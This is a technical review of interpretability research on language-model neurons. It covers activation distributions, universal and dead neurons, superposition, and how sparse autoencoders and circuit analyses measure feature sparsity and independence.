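The average neuron's pre-activations are not far from Gaussian. *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network* (2025) gives figures for several models, including Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, based on 20,000 random tokens from each of three datasets. On average, 65% of a neuron's inputs to the nonlinearity fell within 18–20% of the range between its lowest and highest values, which the paper treats as significant skew. With 20,000 independent Gaussian values, the central 65% would take up about 23% of the range. With a logistic distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, it would take up about 15%. The average neuron thus lies between the two, which is also where Conjecture placed GPT-2's residual stream.

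Some neurons are much less Gaussian than average. In a comment on Conjecture's first post, *basic facts about language model internals 1*, one reader said he had often seen two peaks or heavy skew along directions selected by neurons optimised for sparsity. He gave no counts. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) searched for such neurons systematically. They standardised each neuron's pre-activations and computed the Wasserstein distance to a Gaussian, which is the average distance the values would have to move for the two distributions to match. They then studied the neurons with the largest distances, usually the top 1% of each layer. Because they chose this cutoff, it can't be used to estimate how many neurons have two peaks.

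In OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, the distribution for one example neuron had a roughly Gaussian peak below zero and a slightly bumpy positive tail. In Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU, the distribution for another example neuron had its main peak near zero and extra peaks on the negative side.

Structure on the negative side appears to matter, even though GELU and SiLU map negative inputs to a narrow range of outputs. Kong and colleagues set the negative pre-activations of the top 1% of neurons to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. When they did the same to the most Gaussian neurons, they had to include about 35%, 50% and 20% of each layer, respectively, to raise perplexity by the same amount. Only the intervention on the top 1% greatly lowered scores on grammar tests.

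They also looked at which tokens one of these neurons in Pythia 1.4B separates. From 1,000 random pairs of tokens, they picked the ten whose pre-activations differed most relative to the distance between their inputs. Most involved function words, such as "for" and "the", and in eight of the ten pairs both pre-activations were negative. GELU preserves some of this difference, because it maps −0.75 to −0.17 but −3 to −0.004. In a histogram of activations, both peaks would fall in a thin band beside zero, and if we counted only positive values, the neuron would appear inactive in both cases.

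### Universal neurons in GPT-2

The most detailed statistics on single neurons come from the GPT-2 study by Gurnee and colleagues, which tested whether separately trained models develop the same neurons. They ran 100 million tokens through five models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. For each neuron in the first model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations.

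Gurnee and colleagues then subtracted a baseline correlation, calculated in the same way after mixing each layer's neurons with a random matrix. If a signal is spread over a whole layer, some of the random mixtures will pick it up too, and the subtraction removes it. The remaining correlation depends on individual neurons. They called a neuron universal if this excess correlation was above 0.5, though they say no principled threshold exists. By this definition, 1.23% of neurons were universal in GPT2-medium, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small.

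The pre-activations of universal neurons have very high skewness and kurtosis compared with those of other neurons in the same layer. Their mean is also lower, mainly because of a large negative bias, so universal neurons fire on fewer tokens. The other neurons usually have a skewness of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a Gaussian. These statistics describe single neurons across many tokens, unlike the Gaussian histograms for Spark Transformer.

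Gurnee and colleagues argue that we would expect a monosemantic neuron, one that responds to a single feature, to have high skewness and kurtosis, because it is slightly negative most of the time and strongly positive when its feature appears. Many of the universal neurons they inspected have a clear interpretation. The most common type fires on one word or part of a word, and others fire after a comma, on plurals, or on places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, at least one universal neuron fires most strongly on the letter itself and more weakly on tokens that begin with it.

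However, the correlation between two heavy-tailed neurons depends mostly on whether their rare, large values coincide. Two neurons can pass the test if their strongest activations match, even if their weaker ones differ. Gurnee and colleagues consider a similar explanation for why one model contains several near-copies of a universal neuron. The copies may share a common feature, while each also responds to its own rarer ones.

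Some universal neurons have an extreme tail simply because they respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. The researchers found 105 such neurons. In sequences of 1,024 tokens, a neuron that is on for the marker and off otherwise has a kurtosis of over 1,000, even though its activation doesn't depend on what the text is about.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracks five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appear early and become steadily more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of them remain universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly increases the models' loss. However, they are a small minority of neurons, and the 2024 study left open whether they are even rarer in larger models.

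### Dead neurons and token detectors in OPT

Some neurons never fire. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. They called a neuron dead if it stayed at zero throughout a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopedia articles, computer code and court documents. Larger models had more dead neurons, and in some layers of the largest model over 70% were dead. All the layers with a substantial share of dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and the live neurons in those layers fired less often than live neurons in other layers.

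A neuron that looks dead may fire, but only on rare inputs. If it never fires on 20 million independent tokens, its true firing rate could still be as high as one in seven million, at 95% confidence, and the uncertainty is greater for real text, where tokens are not independent. Even so, the contrast with T5-Base is clear, because the layer Li and colleagues examined had no dead neurons even in a much smaller sample.

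*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) gives a more recent count, using a looser definition and models trained with a penalty on the size of their activations. At the recommended penalty strength, over 30% of neurons did not fire during a training step of about a million tokens. This count is hardly comparable with OPT's, since the penalty directly pushes activations toward zero.

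Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal with a limited number of simple patterns, such as particular words, and that a large model has more than enough neurons for them. If so, this counts against the view that neurons respond to several features because there are more features than neurons. But a ReLU neuron that stops firing also stops receiving gradients, so training may have made these neurons inactive by accident, leaving the features to share the remaining ones. This alternative would still have to explain why the second half of the network has no such inactive neurons.

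The live neurons give some support to the suggestion of spare capacity. Voita and colleagues looked for token detectors, neurons that respond to one to five particular tokens regardless of context. A detector had to fire at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activations. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its neurons. Each usually responds to variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather".

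They also found neurons that are active only when a token falls within certain ranges of positions in the sequence. The pattern holds for encyclopedia text, mathematics and code. A histogram of such a neuron's activations could easily have two separate peaks, though neither would correspond to anything in the text.

### The distribution of a polysemantic neuron

Suppose that superposition holds and that several rare features overlap with one neuron's key. Let pⱼ be the share of tokens on which feature j is active, and ignore tokens with two of these features at once. The density of the pre-activation z is then a mixture:

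density(z) = (1 − Σⱼ pⱼ) g₀(z) + Σⱼ pⱼ gⱼ(z)

Here g₀ is the distribution when none of the features is active, and gⱼ is the distribution when feature j is active. We expect g₀ to be roughly Gaussian, because the activation is then a sum of many small amounts of interference. If each feature has a fixed strength when present, each gⱼ is a copy of g₀, shifted by the feature's strength times its overlap with the key. Features with clearly different overlaps then produce activations in different ranges.

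If strengths vary, the ranges overlap. In the standard toy model of superposition, an active feature takes any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Suppose features A, B and C are equally common, their overlaps with the key are 3, 2 and 1, and there is no other interference. The table shows which feature causes activations of different sizes.

| Activation | Share of active tokens | Due to A | Due to B | Due to C |
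|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 61% | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| 1 to 2 | 28% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 to 3 | 11% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would conclude that the neuron responds to A alone. They would conclude the same if A were ten times rarer than B and C, even though A would then account for less than 5% of the neuron's activity. The histogram has no gaps that would reveal the mistake, because the density falls in steps, which noise would smooth out.

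Real neurons can mislead in the same way. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained sparse probes on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that tries to detect a property of the text using at most k neurons. With k = 1, it finds the single neuron that best indicates the property. For each of 21 compound words, such as "social security", they found many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished the compound from phrases containing only one of its words.

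On a wider range of text, these neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and "International Coven", among others. Over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", as in "Schönheit" (beauty). A larger sample doesn't prevent this error and may make it worse, since it gives very rare features more chances to appear among the strongest activations.

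The histograms for "social security" also look like an overlapping mixture. In three neurons from one layer, activations on this phrase were clearly higher than on phrases with only one of the two words, but other inputs produced an even longer tail, so no threshold on a single neuron could isolate the phrase. Summing the three neurons' activations separated it almost perfectly from everything else, because an unrelated input rarely activates all three.

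Other Pythia neurons seem to have one meaning. Using the probes, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire on nearly all tokens of French text, or on code in a particular programming language. Setting one French neuron to zero increased the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest, with little effect on other text. They think these neurons are monosemantic but stress how hard it would be to rule out a second, very rare feature.

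Voita and colleagues found dedicated neurons in the early layers of OPT models, while the Pythia study found the most superposition in early layers. Part of the Pythia evidence is that neurons in the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as an idealised model of superposition predicts. But the universal neurons in GPT-2, which look monosemantic, also have large weights and negative biases, so these properties don't distinguish monosemantic neurons from neurons in superposition. The findings may also differ because OPT uses ReLU and its largest version is almost ten times the size of the largest Pythia model in the study.

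### Reading examples from the whole range

The obvious remedy is to also read text that activates the neuron more weakly. OpenAI's Neuron Viewer makes this possible for small models such as GPT-2. According to Gerstner and Schütze, it shows text from several parts of a neuron's distribution, from the top 0.1% of activations to the bottom 50%.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and tested how easily one unit's examples could be distinguished from another's in a middle-to-late layer of Gemma 3 4B. When the examples were those with the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as the learned features of a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to imitate the layer. The neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the transcoder's when the examples came from across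 the distribution instead.

They also searched for neurons that detect 1,500 two-token phrases. As classifiers, the best neurons had a mean AUC of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet the text that most strongly activated each of these neurons almost never contained the phrase, so a neuron's strongest examples can fail to show something it detects well.

Grouping the texts that activate a neuron can reveal that it has several meanings. For one neuron, *NeuronScope* (2026) finds three clusters of activating text. A single explanation for all the text had focused on code that selects fields or properties, but one of the clusters consists of unusual runs of vowels or consonants within words. Clustering is useful evidence, but the clusters depend on how the texts are compared, and one broad concept can also split into several clusters.

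*Neurons Speak in Ranges* proposes that each concept occupies its own range of a coordinate's values, and the values for each concept look roughly Gaussian. For example, when Llama-3.2-3B reads news articles about science and technology, those in the middle of one coordinate's range for that topic are about computer chips. Articles near the top are closer to business, such as one about subscription plans, and those near the bottom mention marathon runners or soldiers. Suppressing a coordinate only within one concept's range damaged other concepts less than suppressing the whole coordinate, by up to 25 percentage points.

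This resembles the mixture that superposition predicts, but the evidence is indirect. The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of the hidden states passed between layers, not neurons of a feed-forward layer, and the concepts are dataset labels. A coordinate that varies smoothly with topic would also have a different average for each label, even if it contained no separate features. The test of Gaussian shape also excludes little, because it allows the cumulative distribution to differ from a Gaussian by 10 percentage points, and even a Laplace distribution differs by only about 6.

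### Why a long tail does not imply one meaning

The tail of a neuron's activation distribution shows how often the neuron is strongly active and by how much, but not whether the same thing causes it each time. For example, one neuron might respond to a single feature active on 3% of tokens, and another to ten independent features, each active on 0.3%. If the features are equally strong and their values are Gaussian when active, the first neuron has a kurtosis of 100 and the second about 103. No realistic sample would distinguish the two histograms.

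The reverse inference also fails, because the tail of a neuron's activations depends on the text. A neuron that was fully on for French and off for everything else would have a kurtosis of 98 in a corpus that is 1% French. In a corpus that is half French, its kurtosis would be 1, well below a Gaussian's 3, even though its meaning would be the same.

Even labelled examples can mislead if they leave out the right alternatives. In the Pythia study, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. But paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations by raw count. The rest came from section titles, which were too rare among the randomly chosen comparison tokens to affect the score. The two groups plausibly belong to one broader feature, a title of any kind, but the researchers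 discovered this by reading the examples and could not have learned it from the shape of the distribution.

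## Whether the underlying features are sparse

The toy models' assumption that only a few features are active on any one token predicts how the values of a single coordinate should be distributed. Suppose that a coordinate adds up n independent features with weights of equal size, and that each feature has a standard Gaussian value with probability p and is otherwise zero. On average, k = np features are active. Each feature alone has an excess kurtosis of 3/p − 3, and adding n independent features divides this by n:

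excess kurtosis = (3/p − 3)/n = 3/k − 3/n

If far more features exist than are active on a typical token, this is about 3/k.

With an average of k = 100 active features, the excess kurtosis is 0.03, and distinguishing that from zero would take roughly 100,000 independent values. Near-Gaussian values are therefore compatible with sparse features, but they are just as compatible with dense ones. If there are only 200 features and each is active half the time, 100 are again active on average, and the excess kurtosis is 0.015.

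It is tempting to read the formula backwards. A logistic distribution, which Conjecture fitted to Pythia's residual stream, has an excess kurtosis of 1.2, and solving 3/k = 1.2 gives k = 2.5. That would be very few features for a vector that has to represent both a word and its context. But the calculation relies on equal scales and on independence. To see why independence matters, let K be the number of features active on a particular token. The coordinate is then Gaussian with a variance proportional to K, so over all tokens

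kurtosis = 3 E[K²]/E[K]² = 3(1 + Var(K)/k²)

When the scales are equal, the heavy tails come entirely from variation in K, the number of active features. If features are rare and independent, the variance of K is about equal to its mean, k, so the excess kurtosis is again about 3/k. If features tend to appear together, both the variance and the excess kurtosis are larger. The table shows how much the excess kurtosis can change while k stays at 100.

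| 100 features active on average | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 10,000 independent features of equal strength | 0.03 |
| The same, plus one equally rare feature 26 times as strong | 1.2 |
| 37 features active on half of the tokens, 163 on the other half | 1.2 |
| Exactly 100 active on every token | 0 |

The strong feature in the second row contributes only 6% of the coordinate's variance. Pooling coordinates of different scales, as in the logistic fits, can raise the kurtosis further. So we can infer very little about k from an excess kurtosis of 1.2.

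### Writing a vector as a sparse sum

Whole activation vectors contain more evidence than single coordinates, because a sum of a few features has to lie close to those features' directions. Sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to explain the responses of cells in the visual cortex, searches for such directions. It starts from a collection of vectors x and looks for a dictionary of m directions φⱼ, each of length 1, and for non-negative coefficients αⱼ that rebuild each vector:

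x ≈ Σⱼ αⱼ φⱼ

Both the directions and the coefficients are unknown. The usual method chooses them to minimise

loss = ‖x − Σⱼ αⱼ φⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ αⱼ

averaged over all the vectors. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, and λ sets its weight.

When the dictionary has more directions than the vectors have coordinates, there are usually many ways to rebuild the same vector, and the penalty determines which one is chosen. For example, if the dictionary has three directions in a plane, at 0°, 60° and 120°, a vector of length 1 at 60° equals both the second direction and the sum of the first and third. The coefficients total 1 for the single direction and 2 for the sum, so the penalty is lower for the single direction. That answer is wrong if the first and third features really were active together, so sparse coding can only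 work if such coincidences are rare.

If the features are sparse enough, the method can be very efficient. In theoretical models, Shi and colleagues find that a single linear map needs a vector whose length is nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination of them. Sparse optimisation can do this with a length proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

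### Measuring sparsity from the fit

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) uses sparse coding to test whether activations are sparse sums of feature directions. The algorithm alternates between two steps. With the directions fixed, it finds the direction with the largest dot product with the activation x, sets that direction's coefficient to the dot product minus λ/2, subtracts the direction times its coefficient from x, and repeats until no direction would get a positive coefficient. Then, with the coefficients fixed, it improves the directions by gradient descent.

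The obvious statistic is the number of nonzero coefficients, but on artificial data it overestimated the number of active features. Deng and colleagues preferred what they call the normalised loss:

normalised loss = loss / (λ × average largest coefficient)

If the reconstruction is perfect, this quantity equals the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest coefficient. When the active features are equally strong, this ratio is the number of active features. Any reconstruction error increases the quantity.

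To check the measure, they generated vectors with 256 coordinates as sparse sums of 1,024 features in random directions. Each active feature had a strength between 0 and 1, so the correct value was half the average number of active features. The normalised loss stayed close to the correct value up to about 20 and then levelled off. It also distinguished the sparse sums from Gaussian vectors, vectors of random signs, and Gaussian vectors rescaled to have extremely variable lengths. The rescaled vectors are a useful control because their coordinates have heavy tails without any sparse features.

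The researchers then applied the measure to token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. In every BERT, TinyStories and GPT model they tested, the normalised loss was much lower than for a standard Gaussian, and within the range where the measure had been accurate on artificial data. The sparse sums explained over 90% of the variance. Some of the directions were interpretable, such as those in GPT-2's embedding of "season" for television programmes, seasons of the year and lengths of time. The number of active features rose with the size of the embedding, but more slowly.

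Embeddings describe words in isolation, so Deng and colleagues also ran four small BERT models on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. All layers were sparser than the control data. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest, the next layers were denser, and the last ones were sparser again. Deng and colleagues lacked the computing power to tune λ for each layer, so small differences between layers may not mean much.

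The Gaussian control is also a weaker test than it appears, because a standard Gaussian varies equally in all directions, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A Gaussian cloud that lay almost entirely within 20 of its 256 dimensions would need only about 20 coefficients per vector, so it would count as sparse by this measure. A control with the same covariance as the real activations would be a stricter test.

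The measure could also miss features that are sparse. Deng and colleagues tested data with four and eight times as many features as dimensions, and warn that the measure may fail when the ratio is much larger, because sparse sums of features then begin to look Gaussian. If features point in nearly every direction, no direction stands out, and there is little structure for a dictionary of moderate size to capture. A high normalised loss would therefore be weak evidence against sparse features, although a low one is some evidence for them.

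### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every vector, which is slow for the billions of vectors that a language model produces. A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a single layer. Each of its units, or latents, has an encoder direction eᵢ, a bias cᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ. The autoencoder first computes how active each latent is and then rebuilds the vector:

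fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

where b is a learned offset. In the original version, training minimises the squared error plus λ Σᵢ fᵢ, the same penalty as in sparse coding. Newer versions control the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each vector, while BatchTopK keeps the largest ones across a batch, which lets the number vary between tokens.

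Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic popularised sparse autoencoders in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They chose this method over more powerful algorithms partly because a very powerful one might find features that the model itself cannot access. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a feed-forward layer with 512 neurons. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when it is strongly active. The neuron that correlates best with this latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so an autoencoder can find a rare property that no single neuron isolates.

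More recent autoencoders are much larger. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained them on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 latents respectively and between 80 and 320 active on each token. With 160 active, the average latent in the Gemma autoencoder fires on 0.22% of tokens. At this setting, one design explained 85% of the variance, and only about 0.1% of latents were dead, meaning they fired on fewer than one token in a million. A few latents fire often and many fire very rarely. To imitate this in artificial data, the researchers drew firing rates ranging from about three in a million to 6%.

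The researchers chose the figure of 160 active features per token, just as they chose 80 and 320, so it doesn't show how many features are active in Gemma-2-2B. The activations determine how much error remains at each setting. Even a dense vector allows some compression. In a standard Gaussian vector with 2,304 coordinates, the width of Gemma's residual stream, the 160 largest coordinates contain 35% of the squared length. The autoencoder's 85% is much better, although it also benefits from the unequal variance of real activations.

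The unexplained 15% could contain many features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial vectors of 100 coordinates, built from 3,200 known features, with an average of 20 active in each vector. The autoencoders had the right number of latents, and the right number of them were active. When the features' firing rates varied widely, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

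This can happen because some features fire far more often than others. With rates spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over the range used, the most common 9% of features account for 59% of all feature activity, and the rarest half for only 0.7%. An autoencoder that missed the rarest half would lose very little accuracy. Because the rarest features have the least effect on training, the firing rates of latents may be a poor guide to the firing rates of features.

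Autoencoders can miss common features too. When all 3,200 features were equally frequent, the BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the features, whereas TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The artificial task is harder than the real one in one respect, since it has one active feature for every five dimensions and the Gemma autoencoder has one active latent for every 14. But TopK's success means the task was solvable, and explained variance alone would not have shown that the other designs had failed.

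One can also ask how many features a layer uses across a whole dataset. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compute each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation and combine the shares into a number of effective features:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If the activity is spread evenly over D latents, F equals D, and if a few latents dominate, F is much smaller. In toy models, a measure of superposition based on F correlated at 0.94 with the true value. In compressed transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, F did not exceed the number of neurons. The researchers think this is probably because the inputs in these tasks are not sparse. This agrees with the toy models, in which superposition needs sparse features. However, F depends on how strongly the autoencoder penalises activity, and it does not measure how many features are active at once. A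 layer in which all the features fired on every token could have the same F as one in which they fired on different tokens.

### Does the method create the sparsity it finds?

A TopK autoencoder with k = 32 produces at most 32 active latents for any input vector, so critics can object that the sparsity is a product of the method. To test how far this objection goes, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on both trained and randomized Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three randomized versions: one with the weights from before training, one with new random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained ones, and one with new weights of the same kind but the trained embeddings kept.

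To judge whether the latents were interpretable, a language model read text that activated a latent and described what the latent responded to. The model then used that description to decide whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions did worse. Reconstruction errors were also broadly similar. So a sparse code with a low error doesn't show that a model has learned sparse features, and neither does a set of latents with good descriptions.

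One likely source of the sparsity is the text. Even a random transformer starts with a different vector for each word in its vocabulary, and exactly one word is present at each position, so word identity is about as sparse as a property can be. Random layers need not destroy this structure. If x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature values and the columns of D are their directions, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

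Wx = (WD)z

The directions change, but the feature values are as sparse as before. Heap and colleagues also found that passing vectors through a small random feed-forward network made them easier to code sparsely, even when the inputs were Gaussian. So the architecture may also contribute, much as ReLU networks trained on random data develop sparse firing. Heap and colleagues do not establish which of the two effects matters more in transformers.

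The first reply to the objection is that the method does not succeed on everything. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh Gaussian noise, so the same word had a different vector every time. The autoencoders often explained far less of the variance, and the descriptions scored close to chance. The penalty guarantees that few latents are active, but not that the reconstruction is good. The sparse structure in ordinary activations therefore seems real, even if some of it comes from the text rather than from training.

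Trained models also have different latents from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The researchers claim only that average description scores fail to show what autoencoders have learned from trained models, not that autoencoders have learned nothing.

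Another reply, from Bricken and colleagues, is that an autoencoder is trained without the model's output, so if its latents affect that output in ways that match their descriptions, they must reflect more than patterns in the text. Removing the Arabic latent did make their model worse at predicting Arabic script. They also trained a second model from a different random seed and matched each latent to the most correlated latent in that model. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This comparison is weaker evidence because both models were trained on the same kind of text, and each latent had 4,096 possible matches while each neuron had only 512.

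Results from Korznikov and colleagues weaken the causal argument somewhat. They trained autoencoders whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These did about as well as ordinary autoencoders on a test of editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72), and nearly as well on the quality of descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting named properties with single latents (0.69 against 0.72).

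However, this restriction still left the latents a good deal of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting direction, whereas a random direction in Gemma's residual stream typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature. When the directions were random and fixed, explained variance fell from 85% to 58%, and the editing score of a BatchTopK autoencoder fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. The error nearly tripled for the same number of active latents, so the choice of directions matters. At one setting, though, the random directions worked as well as the learned ones for detecting named properties, with both scoring 0.70.

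### Few neurons decide a given answer

If features were spread thinly over many neurons, explaining a model's behaviour should take far more neurons than latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by looking for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a standard test of subject-verb agreement with four kinds of sentence. Each example pairs two sentences whose subjects differ in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and the outcome is how strongly the model prefers one verb form over the other ("are" over "is").

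For each kind of sentence, they scored every unit on 300 training pairs by multiplying the change in its value between the two sentences by its estimated effect on the outcome. They kept the highest-scoring units, set all the others to their average values, and measured the result on 40 new pairs:

faithfulness = (outcome with the circuit − outcome with no units) / (outcome with the full model − outcome with no units)

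"No units" here means that every unit has its average value. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. The researchers also calculate this fraction with the circuit's own units set to their averages and the other units unchanged. They call the result completeness, and it should be 0 for a perfect circuit.

Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output, even though the output is a linear function of the activations. This fits the idea that the nonlinearity makes neurons special directions. With a standard way of estimating each unit's effect, circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of latents. With a newer method, which treats the nonlinearities as fixed linear operations while it computes gradients, the two were about the same size, and a circuit of about 200 of the model's 458,752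 neurons was almost perfectly faithful and complete.

The comparison is limited because grammatical number is common and simple, so a model might well have dedicated neurons for it. The autoencoders were also trained on the feed-forward outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream, so the comparison doesn't include latents trained on the neurons' own activations. In a second task, Arora and colleagues traced how the model answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores for this question and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, including some for Texas and some for saying a capital's name. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

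More than 200 neurons can be active, because the score measures only a neuron's influence on one choice between two verbs. A neuron with a value of 5 in both "The parents" and "The parent" gets a score of zero because its value does not change, and holding it at its average does no harm if it always has that value. For the same model, Szatkowski and colleagues found a critical sparsity of 52%, which leaves about 220,000 activations per token, roughly a thousand times as many as the agreement circuit. The two experiments use different tasks and different ways of removing units, but the contrast shows how many neurons can be active even when few influence a particular answer.

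Sparse firing does not guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning, either. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models with very sparse activations, down to a single active neuron, and the neurons still responded to several features. They explain this with a model that has one on-or-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens on all other inputs, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though no other neuron is ever active to interfere with it.

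## Whether neurons and features are independent

The standard toy model draws each feature value separately, so the value of one feature carries no information about any other. In the language of probability, two variables X and Y are independent if their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions:

P(X = x, Y = y) = P(X = x) P(Y = y)

Zero correlation is a weaker condition. It requires only that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], which rules out a straight-line relationship and nothing else. Mutual information measures dependence of any kind:

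I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))]

Mutual information is zero only if the variables are independent. If X is a fair coin toss and Y is a copy of it, the mutual information is one bit.

Uncorrelated variables can depend on each other. Suppose two Gaussian coordinates with mean zero are drawn separately for each token, but both have a standard deviation of 1 on one half of the tokens and 3 on the other. Their correlation is zero, and even their signs are independent. But if one coordinate is 6, the token almost certainly belongs to the half with the larger standard deviation, so the other coordinate is probably large in magnitude too. The correlation between their squares is 0.16.

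### Pairs of coordinates

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, measured the mutual information between the signs of two residual stream coordinates, for 1,000 random pairs in each of four models. They measured it once with every token in the vocabulary read on its own, and once with 25,600 tokens of running text. For comparison, they also trained small copies of the toy model of superposition. The table gives the average over pairs.

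| Model | Coordinates | Isolated tokens (bits) | Running text (bits) | Equivalent Gaussian correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 0.0003 | 0.0009 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 0.0008 | 0.0009 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.0036 | 0.0005 | 0.04–0.11 |
| Toy models | 20 | 0.0056–0.0063 | – | 0.14–0.15 |
| Toy models | 5 | 0.043–0.071 | – | 0.37–0.47 |

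The last column translates bits into a more familiar unit. If two coordinates are Gaussian with mean zero and correlation ρ, their signs agree with probability

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

and for small ρ the mutual information between the signs is about 0.29ρ² bits. At ρ = 0.05, the signs agree on 51.6% of tokens. Some pairs are much more dependent than average. The largest value in each test ranged from 0.009 to 0.073 bits, equivalent to correlations of 0.17 to 0.48.

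Using only signs can understate dependence, because signs don't show whether coordinates tend to grow and shrink together, as in the example of the two Gaussians. A coordinate that is positive on 99% of tokens also has a nearly constant sign, which can share at most 0.08 bits with anything else. A finite sample has the opposite effect and exaggerates dependence, because estimated mutual information is never negative. For independent, balanced signs and N independent tokens, the estimate averages about 0.72/N bits. This is negligible for 25,600 independent tokens, but the running text came from only 200 documents, so its tokens aren't independent. If it were equivalent to 1,000 independent tokens, chance alone would produce about 0.0007 bits, which is close to several of the measured values. The figures for isolated tokens don't have this problem.

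Nalagatla and colleagues argue that the toy model's dependence comes from having to fit many features into very few dimensions, and that real models do not seem to be under this constraint. They describe the 20-dimensional toy models as within the range of real ones, although the toy models' values are higher than all eight averages for real models.

However, low dependence between coordinates is weak evidence against superposition, because superposition can produce it. Suppose m independent features of equal strength point in random directions. Each feature adds a positive or negative amount to the covariance of two coordinates, and these amounts mostly cancel, leaving a typical correlation of 1/√m. The two 20-dimensional toy models represented 41 and 46 features, for which the formula gives 0.16 and 0.15, close to the values in the table. With 10,000 features it gives 0.01, or about 0.00003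 bits. The real models' values for isolated tokens are 10 to 120 times higher, so their coordinates are much more dependent than this simple version of superposition predicts. A few unusually strong features could cause this, as could features that tend to occur together.

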